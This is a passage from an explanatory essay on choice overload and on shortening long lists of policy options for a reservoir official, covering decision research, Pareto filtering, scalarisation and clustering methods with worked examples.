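The number of options alone is a poor measure of the work of comparing them. With k policies and m objectives, the official's table contains k × m values, and there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of policies to compare.

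| Policies (k) | Objectives (m) | Values in the table | Possible pairs | Comparisons if the official keeps the better of two each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 190 | 19 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 10 | 4 |

Going from 5 policies to 20 quadruples the number of values but increases the number of pairs nineteenfold, from 10 to 190. At 20 seconds a pair, comparing every pair would take an official under four minutes for 5 policies and over an hour for 20.

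The second and third rows have the same number of values, but they require very different work from the reviewer. Twenty policies on three objectives require many simple comparisons. With five policies on twelve objectives, the reviewer makes only a few comparisons, but each is hard because it involves weighing twelve differences.

Few people would compare all 190 pairs among 20 options, and an official with settled preferences can find the favourite with 19 comparisons. Checking more pairs is useful mainly when the official is still working out what they want. For example, they might prefer C to B and B to A, but A to C, which would show that their preferences weren't settled.

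### From comparing to eliminating

People also change their method as the list grows. In *Task Complexity and Contingent Processing in Decision Making*, John Payne (1976) asked people to choose an apartment from sets of up to twelve. He hid facts such as the rent and the noise level until the person asked to see them, so he could record what each person looked up. With two apartments, people's searches were consistent with weighing good points against bad ones. With larger sets, they tried to eliminate some apartments quickly, after looking at little information about them.

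Amos Tversky had already described a method of this kind in *Elimination by Aspects* (1972). The person picks one aspect, such as "flood damage of $5 million or less", and drops every option that lacks it. The person then picks another aspect that separates the remaining options, and continues until one option is left. More important aspects are more likely to be picked first.

Suppose the official's short list has these six policies, none of which dominates another. The last column values each percentage point of demand and each 10 GWh at $1 million, as the official did earlier, and then subtracts flood damage.

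| Policy | Flood damage ($ million a year) | Water demand met (%) | Power (GWh a year) | Value ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 88 | 310 | 115 |
| B | 9 | 97 | 330 | 121 |
| C | 6 | 92 | 360 | 122 |
| E | 7 | 96 | 390 | **128** |
| F | 5 | 85 | 350 | 115 |
| G | 8 | 98 | 300 | 120 |

The official hasn't worked out the last column and instead looks for options with flood damage of at most 5, demand of at least 95% and power of at least 350.

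If the official starts with flood damage, only policies A and F remain. Neither meets 95% of demand, so that aspect doesn't narrow the choice, and the official then eliminates A on power. The official adopts F, which ties with A for the lowest value. Policy E, the best of the six, is eliminated in the first step because its flood damage is $2 million too high, and the official never looks at its water and power scores.

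Starting with demand leaves B, E and G, and considering power next leaves only E. Starting with power leaves C, E and F, and the result depends on which aspect comes next. If all orders of the three aspects are equally likely, the official picks E and F half the time each. The average value is 121.5, barely above the 120.2 from choosing one of the six at random.

I chose these scores and cutoffs to make elimination look bad, and it often does better.

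Elimination by aspects saves reading (10 of the 18 values when flood damage comes first), and it is safe when a cutoff marks a real limit, such as the highest water level the dam can withstand. It is dangerous when the reviewer treats a preference as a limit. *A Typology of Decision-Making Tasks for Visualization* (Brumar, Molnar and colleagues, 2024) separates deciding which options are best from deciding which ones meet a threshold. Elimination by aspects replaces the first task with a series of threshold decisions.

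Xu and colleagues' participants chose among AI-generated drone designs and gave reasons that look a lot like elimination. One immediately ruled out three designs for being asymmetrical. Another wrote that "among the designs that look reasonable, Design K has the best statistics". In the problem with eight designs, the best-scoring design was asymmetrical, so anyone who began by removing odd-looking designs eliminated it. Removing it may have been reasonable, because a strange design can have faults that a simulator misses.

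It would help to know which objectives a reviewer attends to, since the choice can depend heavily on which one comes first. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows how to estimate this from people's choices, provided an analyst can observe what they choose when shown only some of the attributes. One of its two models considers only which option ranks first on each attribute, while the other uses the full ranking. The difference matters for a compromise like C, which has the second-highest value of the six policies but doesn't rank first on any attribute.

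### Eye movements and brain scans

Eye tracking can show which options a person looked at before choosing. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (2011), Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues gave people three seconds to choose a snack from a set of 4, 9 or 16. At a typical three or four glances a second, a person can make about ten glances in that time, too few to look at all sixteen snacks.

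People chose well among the snacks they had seen. Their early glances were no more likely to land on good snacks than on bad ones. They decided when to stop looking by combining optimal search, which continues while another look is worth the time, with satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. They also looked more often at certain parts of the screen, which biased their choices.

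In this experiment, the main problem with large sets was that people missed some of the options, not that they compared them badly. The number of snacks they looked at doesn't apply to reservoir policies, because people recognise a snack at a glance and know whether they like it. But an official with a deadline could also miss options in a long list, and might never look at a good policy near the end.

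In *Choice Overload Reduces Neural Signatures of Choice Set Value in Dorsal Striatum and Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2018), Reutskaja and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose a photograph from sets of 6, 12 or 24. Activity in the dorsal striatum and anterior cingulate cortex, which other research links to weighing rewards and costs, was highest with 12 photographs.

This is weak evidence for a best number of 12. Only three set sizes were tested, so the true peak could be well above or below 12, and brain activity doesn't measure how good a choice is. The result fits better with reports of how people feel, such as the finding in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) that satisfaction rises with the number of options and then falls.

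### Measuring choice error

A person choosing from a longer list will pick the best option less often even if their judgement stays just as good, because there are more rivals to mistake for it. Survey researchers separate the two effects with a logit model, in which the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(λV_i) / Σ_j exp(λV_j).

V_i is the value of option i, and the sum runs over all the options on the list. A higher λ means smaller errors. If the list holds only C and B, worth 122 and 121, and λ = 1, the official picks C 73% of the time. Adding G, worth 120, lowers this to 67% with no change in λ. If the official's errors doubled in size, λ would fall to 0.5, and the official would pick C over B only 62% of the time. To tell whether there is a limit on comparison, we need to know whether λ falls as the list grows.

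DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, found in survey data that errors first shrank and then grew as the number of alternatives rose, possibly because a few more alternatives make it easier to find one that clearly suits, until the added complexity outweighs this benefit. Caussade and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choice Experiment Estimates*, asked drivers to choose among three, four or five routes, and errors were smallest with four. The number of attributes describing each route affected errors more than the number of routes did.

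These studies come closest to measuring how a list's length affects judgement, but the sets were small and the choices hypothetical. The model also assumes that people weigh all the attributes. If some respondents switch to eliminating options, their change of method appears as error in the model, so a lower λ doesn't show that people have reached the limit of what they can compare.

The drone experiment is a newer test with larger sets. Xu and colleagues gave 156 students, 29 of them drone hobbyists, three problems with 2, 8 and 16 designs. Given only performance data, 97% picked the best of two designs, 48% the best of eight and 41% the best of sixteen. Random guessing would have been right 50%, 13% and 6% of the time. The researchers suggest that larger sets exceeded people's mental capacity, but note that they hadn't set out to test set size.

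The problems also differed in trade-offs, not just length. The pair required none, because the better design hovered twice as long, lifted nearly twice as much and cost less. In the set of sixteen, the "best" design cost $1,584, and 24% of participants preferred one that cost $646, hovered almost as long and lifted much less. The scoring gave equal weight to hover time, cost, maximum lift and effective lift, which is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight. That comes close to counting lift twice, and someone who cared more about cost could reasonably disagree about which design was best.

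Doubling the number of designs from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy by only about 6 percentage points. With just two designs to compare, adding a picture of each one to the performance data lowered accuracy by 33 points.

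## What experiments find when the set grows

The drone experiment scored each pick against a best answer, which is unusual in research on set size. Most experiments record whether people choose anything, or how satisfied they are with their choice. Psychologists call it choice overload when a larger set makes people give up more often, like their choice less or choose worse.

### Jams, chocolates and essays

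Much of this research began with three experiments that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. The review *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes them. In one, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery shop with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Every shopper who came to the table got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. More shoppers came when there were 24 jams, but of the 249 people in the comparison, only 3% of those who saw 24 jams bought one, against 30% of those who saw 6.

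Some of the extra visitors to the larger table may have been just curious. But curiosity alone could explain a tenfold drop in the share who bought only if that table had attracted ten times as many people.

In the chocolate experiment, 67 people chose from either 6 or 30 exotic chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group. Of those who chose from 30, 12% took a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, compared with 48% of those who chose from 6. In the remaining experiment, people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from.

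The jam and chocolate experiments measured how willing people were to choose and how satisfied they were afterwards. Nobody can say which group of jam shoppers chose better, because there is no best jam. Willingness and satisfaction matter a lot to a shop, but less to an official who has to adopt some policy by October.

### Two meta-analyses that seem to disagree

Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found no choice overload. Attempts with chocolates (80 people) and jelly beans (66 people) also found none.

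Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined all the experiments they could find, published or not, which gave them 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. For each condition, they divided the difference between the small and large sets by the standard deviation. A positive number means overload, and a negative one means more options were better. The chocolate study scored 0.88 and the jam study 0.77. The average across all 63 conditions was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

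Although the average effect is near zero, the results varied more than chance would explain, which suggests that larger sets do harm in some situations and good in others. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a variance of 0.12 (a standard deviation of about 0.35). If those effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, roughly 30% of conditions have an overload effect above 0.2, and roughly 26% have a benefit above 0.2.

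However, a few extreme results account for most of this variation. When Scheibehenne and colleagues left out the six highest and six lowest results, the average effect stayed at zero and the share of variation not due to chance fell from 68% to 22%. They also found more overload in published experiments than in unpublished ones, and in older experiments than in recent ones, probably because journals had favoured striking results.

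Five years later, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people and concluded that choice overload is real. They identified four moderators, which are conditions that change the size of an effect: the complexity of the set of options, the difficulty of the task, people's uncertainty about their preferences, and their goal. The overall effect was significant when they accounted for these moderators.

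Both results can be right. The near-zero average comes from the mix of experiments that researchers happened to have run by 2009, and a different mix would have a different average. Scheibehenne and colleagues' data include several experiments that compared the same two set sizes under an easier and a harder condition.

| Easier condition / harder condition | Set sizes | Effect when easier | Effect when harder |
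|---|---|---|---|
| Pencils described by 1 attribute / by 6 | 6 and 30 | −0.12 | 0.81 |
| MP3 players described by 4 attributes / by 9 | 6 and 30 | −0.28 | 0.54 |
| Choosing a chocolate at leisure / in a hurry | 6 and 30 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| An ideal chocolate in mind / no ideal | 4 and 16 | −0.36 | 0.72 |
| Deciding to buy jelly beans before picking a kind / after | 10 and 50 | −0.67 | 0.22 |

The larger set helped or made little difference in the easier conditions, and hurt in all the harder ones. These experiments were small, so the individual numbers are very uncertain. The one that varied how long people had to choose a chocolate had only 21 people in each of its two conditions. Researchers also picked these conditions because they expected them to matter. Scheibehenne and colleagues found no single condition that reliably produced overload.

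*Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) reports that a later meta-analysis by McShane and Böckenholt (2018) also found strong evidence of overload and used the same four moderators. The trade magazine Retail Focus cites another meta-analysis, from January 2025, as showing mixed effects, but doesn't name it. It may be Victor Mejía's, which the Academy of Marketing Science's *What Drives Perceived Variety* summarises. Mejía studied how varied a set looks to shoppers, not whether it overloads them. He found that each added item increases the impression of variety by less, and that people overlook differences that are hard to see. An official could therefore have forty policies and still feel that they offered little choice.

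### The four moderators at the reservoir

The complexity of a set depends partly on how its options compare. If one option is clearly the best, the choice is easy no matter how many others there are. Scheibehenne and colleagues therefore expect overload only when no option stands out and few are dominated. A Pareto set has no dominated options, so the official has fewer policies to read but can't easily reject any of them.

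Comparing options is harder under a deadline or when each option has a long list of scores. The pencil and MP3 player results suggest that an official who sees three scores per policy could compare more policies than one who sees twelve. Officials also have to defend their choices, and in an earlier experiment Scheibehenne and colleagues found overload when people knew they would have to justify theirs. This may be because the best options in a large set are more alike, which makes it harder to explain choosing one over the others.

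People with an ideal chocolate in mind did better with the larger set, and people without one did worse. An official who hasn't decided what a percentage point of water demand is worth is also very unsure of their preferences. Deciding that before opening the list might help the official in a similar way to having an ideal chocolate in mind.

The last moderator is the person's goal. Chernev and colleagues found more overload when people cared more about saving effort. Zhang and Xu distinguish people who have to choose from those who are only browsing, for whom set size should matter less either way. People who used the Bureau of Reclamation's web tool to look through hundreds of strategies for the Colorado River were browsing, whereas the official who has to sign the decision must choose.

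The order of the official's questions may matter too. An official who first decides to replace the old rules, and then looks for new ones, resembles the people who decided to buy jelly beans before picking a kind, and who benefited from having more options. An official who picks a favourite policy and then asks whether to adopt it resembles the group that did worse.

### Is there a best number in the middle?

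People prefer two options to one, so if satisfaction falls as a set becomes very large, it must rise first. Researchers call this pattern an inverted U. In Zhang and Xu's explanation, more options make a good match more likely, but they also take more effort to compare and give people more to regret.

An experiment with one small set and one large set cannot detect that satisfaction rises and then falls as the set grows. Suppose the official's satisfaction with k policies is 12 ln(k) − k, where 12 ln(k) is the benefit and k is the burden. Satisfaction then peaks at 12 policies. Here is what three different experiments would find.

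| Set sizes compared | Satisfaction with the smaller set | Satisfaction with the larger set | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 24 | 10.2 | 14.1 | More options are better |
| 6 and 21 | 15.5 | 15.5 | Set size has no effect |
| 6 and 24 | 15.5 | 14.1 | Choice overload |

All three results come from the same person, and none of them shows that 12 is best. The last result would look the same if satisfaction fell steadily from the first policy onwards. Researchers need to test at least three set sizes to detect a peak.

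Moderators can make this curve steeper or flatter, so that the wrong number of options does more or less harm, or they can move its peak. Someone who knows reservoirs well may find the effort a burden only with a longer list. If we change the 12 in the formula to 20, the peak moves to 20 policies, and an experiment with 6 and 24 policies would find that 24 are better than 6. Zhang and Xu expect familiarity to move the peak towards larger sets and time pressure to move it towards smaller ones.

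They use mathematics and simulations to argue that a particular pattern of disagreement among two-set experiments is likely only if the curve is an inverted U and the moderators move its peak. They find this pattern in the published results. This is good but indirect evidence for the shape, and it doesn't show where the peak is for any particular person.

Scheibehenne and colleagues looked for a curve in their 63 conditions by plotting the effect against the size of the large set. The best-fitting curve explained only 2% of the variation. There may be no inverted U, or the peak may fall at a different set size in each experiment.

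A few researchers have tested more than two set sizes. Shah and Wolford (2007) offered people between 2 and 20 pens, in steps of two, and Reutskaja and Hogarth (2009) offered between 5 and 30 gift boxes, in steps of five. Both studies suggested a rise followed by a fall as the set grew. But the pen study had only about ten people for each set size, too few to locate a peak with any precision. And if the peak moves with time, familiarity and the number of attributes, the best number of pens is a poor guide to the best number of reservoir policies.

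### Tasks with a right answer

To find out whether people choose worse from a larger set, researchers need options with known values. Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2012), in *Age Effects and Heuristics In Decision Making*, devised a card game with such options. The screen showed how many cards of each kind were in a deck of 100 and which kinds each option covered. Participants chose an option, drew one card, and won $1 if their option covered it. In one task, option C covered 71 of the 100 cards, and the other three covered 66, 62 and 50. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose C, so the researchers didn't need to know the participants' tastes.

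The 127 participants each made four choices from 4 options and four choices from 13.

| | 4 options | 13 options |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the best option | 47% | 35% |
| Would have picked the best option by guessing | 25% | 8% |
| Picked an option within 10% of the best | 72% | 58% |

Across all the tasks, the chosen option was worth 86% of the best one on average. But even a random pick was worth quite a lot, and people got only 47% of the way from random choice to perfect choice. Besedeš and colleagues don't break these figures down by set size, because a mistake loses more value in some tasks than in others.

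They argue that the decline was not simply a product of the design, since people did much better than chance with both set sizes. But people could beat chance with both and still do worse with the larger set only because it has more rivals, as in the logit model. With 4 options, people picked the best one 47% of the time, 2.7 times as often as the average rival. If this ratio had stayed the same with 13 options, they would have picked the best one only 18% of the time. They picked it 35% of the time, a ratio of 6.5. The fall from 47% to 35% is therefore weak evidence that people's judgement got worse, though the higher ratio doesn't show that it improved, because in half of the 13-option tasks the best option was far ahead of the others.

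Whether the nine extra options could help depended on the deck. With one deck, they were all worse than the best of the original four, so they could only make the best option harder to find. With the other, they raised the best available chance of winning from 71% to 96%. Someone who found that 96% option only half the time, and otherwise took an option with a 50% chance, would still win 73% of the time, more than a perfect judge could with the original four.

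A reviewer can therefore pick the best option less often from a longer list and still end up with a better option. Adding random policies from the pool is a bit like using the second deck, because any of them might be better than everything already on the list. If an accurate AI system has put the best policies first, adding more is closer to using the first deck.

Besedeš and colleagues' estimates imply that going from 4 options to 13 lowered accuracy by roughly 8 percentage points for participants up to 60, and by more than 20 for those over 60. Older participants relied more on counting ticks, which favours options that cover many kinds of card, including rare ones. An official would make a similar mistake by counting the objectives a policy does well on, ignoring how much each matters.

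The researchers also tested whether people would do better with more money at stake. They recruited 63 new participants, aged 18 to 40 or over 60, and offered $10 per task instead of $1. These participants spent 22% longer on each choice, but the younger ones found the best option 57% of the time, compared with 56% for the same tasks at $1. The older ones found it 21% of the time, compared with 32%, although the evidence for a real decline is weak. Ten dollars is tiny compared with the cost of a flood, but the result suggests that more motivation isn't enough to help people find the best option.

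### Choosing insurance

Insurance is closer to the official's problem, because plans differ in several ways and the right one depends on the person. In *How individuals choose health insurance*, Schram and Sonnemans (2011) had people choose policies in a laboratory and varied the number of policies, the cost of switching and how fast participants' simulated health declined. Most people compared one feature across several policies rather than studying one policy at a time. Besedeš and colleagues summarise an earlier version, which ran for 35 periods. In that version, decisions got worse as the number of plans rose from 4 to 10, but people also switched plans more often, so the larger set did not make them reluctant to choose.

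Several studies concern Medicare Part D, the prescription drug insurance introduced by the US government in 2006, which required older Americans to choose among 40 or more private plans. Hanoch, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *How Much Choice Is Too Much?*, showed 192 people either 3, 10 or 20 made-up plans and asked four factual questions about them. People who saw more plans answered fewer questions correctly. Participants aged 65 or older were less likely than younger ones to identify the cheapest plan overall, but more likely to say they were very confident in their choice. A reviewer's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether a list is too long.

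In *Aging and choice*, Tanius, Wood and colleagues (2009) found that fewer people chose the right plan from 24 options than from 6. Skill with numbers and speed of thinking affected performance, but age did not. The two papers share three authors, and each reports on 192 people, half of them 65 or older. They may well describe the same participants, so they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. Besedeš and colleagues object that Tanius and colleagues had no objective measure of how good each plan was.

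These experiments don't measure how much a real buyer would gain from a shorter list, but Abaluck and Gruber estimated this from people's actual choices of drug plans. They found that limiting older people to the three plans with the lowest average cost would probably have made them better off, provided that insurers didn't respond by changing their plans. This supports a shorter list only if it keeps the cheap plans, because cutting at random could have removed the cheapest one.

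Choice overload predicts that people will stay in the plan they have and become less likely to leave as time passes. Jonathan Ketcham and colleagues tested this on real buyers, using Medicare Part D records, and found that people who had been in a plan longer were no less likely to switch, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Medicare Part D Plans* (2015).

### Doctors and voters

Expertise should help if it gives people clear preferences. In Scheibehenne and colleagues' analysis, the overload effect was 0.5 lower when participants had expertise or already knew what they wanted. But an expert can know every option well and still have no favourite. Besedeš and colleagues cite two studies, by Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) and by Roswarski and Murray (2006), in which physicians with more drugs to choose from were less likely to prescribe any.

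These results suggest that a longer list can make even experts more likely to stick with the status quo. They don't show that the physicians chose badly, because prescribing nothing may sometimes have been the right decision. If the reservoir official rejects every policy, the current rules stay in force, even if several of the policies would have been better.

Similar evidence comes from retirement savings, where the stakes are high. Iyengar and colleagues found in 2004 that fewer employees took part when their companies offered more plans. But this is a correlation, and the companies may have differed in other ways.

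Elections show how people choose among many options when they have plenty of time. In *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior*, Haruhara (2026) studied 165 municipal elections in Tokyo between 1987 and 2023, with an average of 51 candidates each. Before each election, households receive a pamphlet describing the candidates. A lottery decides which page each candidate appears on, so front-page candidates should be no better on average than the others. Appearing on the front page still raised a candidate's chance of winning by 4.0 percentage points.

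Haruhara tested whether the front-page advantage grows with the number of candidates. An exciting election might attract both more candidates and more careful readers, so comparing crowded elections with less crowded ones could be misleading. Haruhara instead used the length of the pamphlet, which increases with the number of candidates under local rules that didn't change during the period studied. Through this effect on length alone, each additional candidate increased the front-page advantage by 0.32 percentage points. If the effect stays constant, ten more candidates would nearly double the advantage. The back-page advantage did not increase significantly.

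Voters could keep the pamphlet at home for days, so lack of time is not an obvious explanation. Haruhara interprets the result as a sign that voters simplify their search as the number of candidates grows. But a single vote rarely decides an election, so voters have less reason to read to the end than an official who makes a decision alone. The study also can't show whether the winners were worse than the candidates they beat.

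Haruhara reviews other research with similar results. In a street survey in Brazil, Aguilar and colleagues (2015) found that people were more likely to pick a candidate of their own race when choosing from 12 candidates than from 3. In several other studies, the advantage of being near the top of the ballot grew with the number of names on it. The evidence on whether voters give up altogether is mixed. Some researchers found more deliberately spoiled ballots when there were more candidates, and others found higher turnout.

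## Removing dominated options and grouping similar ones

If people miss good options in a long list, it makes sense to shorten the list before anyone reads it. A computer can start by discarding dominated policies and near-duplicates, without knowing what the official wants. This often removes most of the pool when there are two or three objectives, but it may remove very little when there are eight, and the remaining policies then have to be sorted into groups.

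### How many options survive

To remove dominated policies, a program goes through the 200 policies one at a time and keeps a list of survivors. If a survivor dominates the next policy, the program discards that policy. Otherwise the program adds the policy to the list and deletes any survivors the new policy dominates. This takes at most 19,900 comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

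How many policies survive depends on the scores. Suppose that every score is an independent random number and that there are no ties. Write E(n, m) for the average number of survivors among n policies with m objectives. With one objective only the best policy survives, so E(n, 1) = 1. For more objectives,

E(n, m) = E(1, m − 1)/1 + E(2, m − 1)/2 + … + E(n, m − 1)/n.

To see why, we can rank the policies from best to worst on the last objective. Only higher-ranked policies can dominate a given policy, and they are all better on that objective. The policy in place i is therefore undominated exactly when it belongs to the Pareto set of the first i policies on the other m − 1 objectives. That set has E(i, m − 1) members on average, and each of the i policies is equally likely to be one of them, so the chance is E(i, m − 1)/i. Adding these chances gives the formula.

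With two objectives, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200, or 5.9. Each later row is calculated from the results in the row before it.

| Objectives | Average survivors from 200 policies | Average survivors from 20,000 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 18 | 56 |
| 4 | 39 | 201 |
| 5 | 67 | 553 |
| 8 | 150 | about 4,000 |

Adding objectives increases the number of surviving policies much more than adding policies does. With two objectives, making the pool a hundred times as large adds only four or five survivors, because their number grows with the logarithm of the size of the pool. *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* (2018) uses this result for any distribution in which the two scores are independent.

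Real scores are rarely independent. Fewer policies survive than under independence if those that do well on one objective also tend to do well on the others, but the reservoir's objectives tend to conflict, so more survive. As an extreme case, suppose the scores are positive, add up to at most 1, and are spread evenly over all the combinations this allows. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) studies points distributed this way. Of 200 such policies, about 24 would survive with two objectives and about 77 with three.

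An optimiser may already have removed the dominated options. None of the 2,500 Nechí policies was dominated on the scores used to find them, so filtering again on those scores would have removed nothing. In *Multicriteria Optimization Techniques for Understanding the Case Mix Landscape of a Hospital*, Burdett, Corry and colleagues (2023) consider which mix of patients a hospital should treat, a problem that can have one objective for each medical specialty. They report that an earlier method took about two days to find some 20,000 mixes, none of which dominated another.

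### Tiny differences

Removing dominated options will keep a policy that generates slightly more power than any other, even if it is much worse on everything else. It can also keep two nearly identical policies, as long as each is slightly better than the other on something.

As one remedy, Burdett and colleagues describe dividing the range of each objective into intervals, which splits the possible scores into boxes, and then keeping a set number of policies per box, often one. For the reservoir, the intervals might be $1 million of flood damage, two percentage points of demand and 20 GWh of power. The official should choose these widths, or at least approve them, since they determine which differences count as too small to matter. Two similar policies can still both remain if a boundary separates them. If one interval ends at 360 GWh, for example, policies that generate 359 and 361 GWh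 land in different boxes.

The filter can also remove too much, because it compares policies only on the objectives it was given. If policy D from the first example were much better for fish than policy C, discarding D would be a mistake, and the three scores would not show it. Keeping the discarded policies on file takes almost no effort, in case somebody adds an objective later.

### Why not rank by a weighted sum?

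Giving each objective a weight, adding up the weighted scores and keeping the policies with the highest totals can drop a good compromise. Suppose the official has four possible actions before a storm, each scored from 0 to 10 on flood protection and on water saved.

| Action | Flood protection | Water saved | Average | Largest shortfall from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 9 |
| X | 9 | 1 | 5.0 | 9 |
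| Y | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 6 |
| Z | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 9 |

A short list of the three actions with the highest average scores would contain W, Z and X. It would include X, which W dominates, and leave out Y, which no action dominates and which is the only one that scores more than 1 on both objectives.

No choice of weights can put Y first. If flood protection has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, then W scores 1 + 9w and Z scores 10 − 9w. These scores add up to 11, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more, while Y always scores 4. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* calls this a serious drawback of weighted sums. They can reach every Pareto-optimal option when the Pareto set curves outwards, but they can miss options where it curves inwards, as it does at Y.

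*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same problem affects reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns a policy by trial and error. Weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies that always take the same action in the same situation. The paper cites a proof that the problem disappears if policies can choose actions at random. In the example, an official who tossed a coin between W and Z would average 5.5 on both objectives, which beats Y. But each storm would bring either a flood or an empty reservoir, and an official who can't accept either would reasonably prefer Y.

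Qiu and colleagues favour Tchebycheff scalarisation, which scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal on any objective. With equal weights Y wins, because its largest shortfall is 6 and the others' is 9. Changing the weights can make any Pareto-optimal option come first. Removing dominated options first is still worthwhile, because a dominated option can tie with the one that dominates it, as X does with W here.

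### Near-copies in a pool of AI outputs

When a language model writes the options, many of them may say the same thing in different words. Si, Yang and Hashimoto measured this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) by having a model write about 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. Software converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they counted two ideas as duplicates if the similarity between their lists was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Only about 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, were distinct.

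That was a 2024 model, but the repetition has persisted since, and using several models may not solve it. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers fell mainly into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Plans for a dam might vary more or less than metaphors do, so anyone who generates a pool of options should measure how much it repeats.

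The number of distinct options can itself mislead if most of the pool belongs to one type. A better measure is the effective number of options,

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_g²),

where p₁ to p_g are the shares of the pool in each of g groups of near-copies. The sum is the chance that two options drawn at random, with replacement, belong to the same group. N is therefore the number of equally large groups that would give the same chance.

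Suppose the 200 policies are of five types. N is 5 if there are 40 policies of each type, but only 1.5 if there are 160 of one type and 10 of each of the others. A random short list of six would include between three and four types on average in the first case, but about two in the second.

If the program removes near-copies first, both pools contain five options and this difference disappears. The program should keep the best-scoring member of each group rather than the first it finds. Options with almost identical wording can still differ in an important detail. For example, of "release water when the lake reaches 90 metres" and "release water when the lake reaches 95 metres", one may flood the town. Where a simulation exists, comparing the policies' simulated effects is safer than comparing their wording.

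### Grouping by score

After these steps the official may still have 80 policies, all distinct and none dominated. The six policies from the earlier elimination example can also show how clustering groups policies by score.

| Policy | Flood damage ($ million a year) | Water demand met (%) | Power (GWh a year) | Normalised scores (flood, water, power) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 88 | 310 | 1.00, 0.23, 0.11 |
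| B | 9 | 97 | 330 | 0.00, 0.92, 0.33 |
| C | 6 | 92 | 360 | 0.60, 0.54, 0.67 |
| E | 7 | 96 | 390 | 0.40, 0.85, 1.00 |
| F | 5 | 85 | 350 | 0.80, 0.00, 0.56 |
| G | 8 | 98 | 300 | 0.20, 1.00, 0.00 |

The last column rescales each objective so that the worst of the six gets 0 and the best gets 1. Without this step, power would largely determine the groups because its numbers vary most. Using the raw scores to form three groups puts A with B and G, although B and G cause at least twice as much flood damage as A.

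Rescaling assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally on every objective, so $5 million of flood damage counts the same as 13 percentage points of water demand, even though the official valued those 13 points at $13 million. An analyst who knows the official's prices could use them to set the scales. Without that information, the analyst is implicitly making up prices.

The most common clustering method is k-means, where k is the number of groups (often, but not always, the same as the length of the short list). It works as follows.

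1. Pick k starting points, for example policies A, B and C.
2. Put each policy in the group of the nearest point. F joins A, G joins B, and E joins C.
3. Move each point to the average scores of its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no policy changes groups.

Nothing changes here after the first round. The groups are A and F, which limit floods; B and G, which supply the most water; and C and E, which generate the most power.

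Hierarchical clustering starts with each of the six policies in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. It joins B to G, then C to E, then A to F, which produces the same three groups. The result is a tree, so an official can start with two broad groups and split whichever looks promising.

A self-organising map sorts policies into the cells of a grid. Each cell has a typical set of scores. During training, the program finds the cell whose scores are closest to each policy's, then moves the scores of that cell and its neighbours towards the policy's. Because neighbours move together, neighbouring cells end up with similar policies. This is useful in a negotiation, where one party can ask what would happen if they moved one cell to the left.

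### Choosing the number of groups

One way to choose k is to try several values and measure how far the policies lie from the average of their group. For the six policies, the sum of the squared distances is:

| Number of groups | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0 |

The sum always falls as groups are added, so analysts look for an elbow, the point after which it falls much more slowly. Here the elbow is at three groups.

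But if an official has time for only two groups, the grouping depends on the method. The best k-means division is A, C and F against B, E and G. Hierarchical clustering gives A and F against the rest if it measures the distance between two groups by their farthest members, and B and G against the rest if it uses their nearest members. C and E lie between the other two pairs, and no method can determine where they really belong.

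Large Pareto sets often have the same problem. When reservoir policies range gradually from favouring flood control to favouring water supply, the boundaries between groups are arbitrary, though the groups are still useful.

The number of groups sometimes has little to do with the data. Li and Li (2018), in *Two-Step Many-Objective Optimal Power Flow Based on Knee Point-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm*, divided possible operating plans for a power grid into four groups because they had four objectives, including cost and pollution. They then took the plan closest to an ideal from each group. But compromises between objectives could easily form a fifth group, or two objectives could improve together, leaving only three groups. Their method, fuzzy c-means, does let a plan belong partly to several groups, which suits a policy like C.

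### Similar results from different actions

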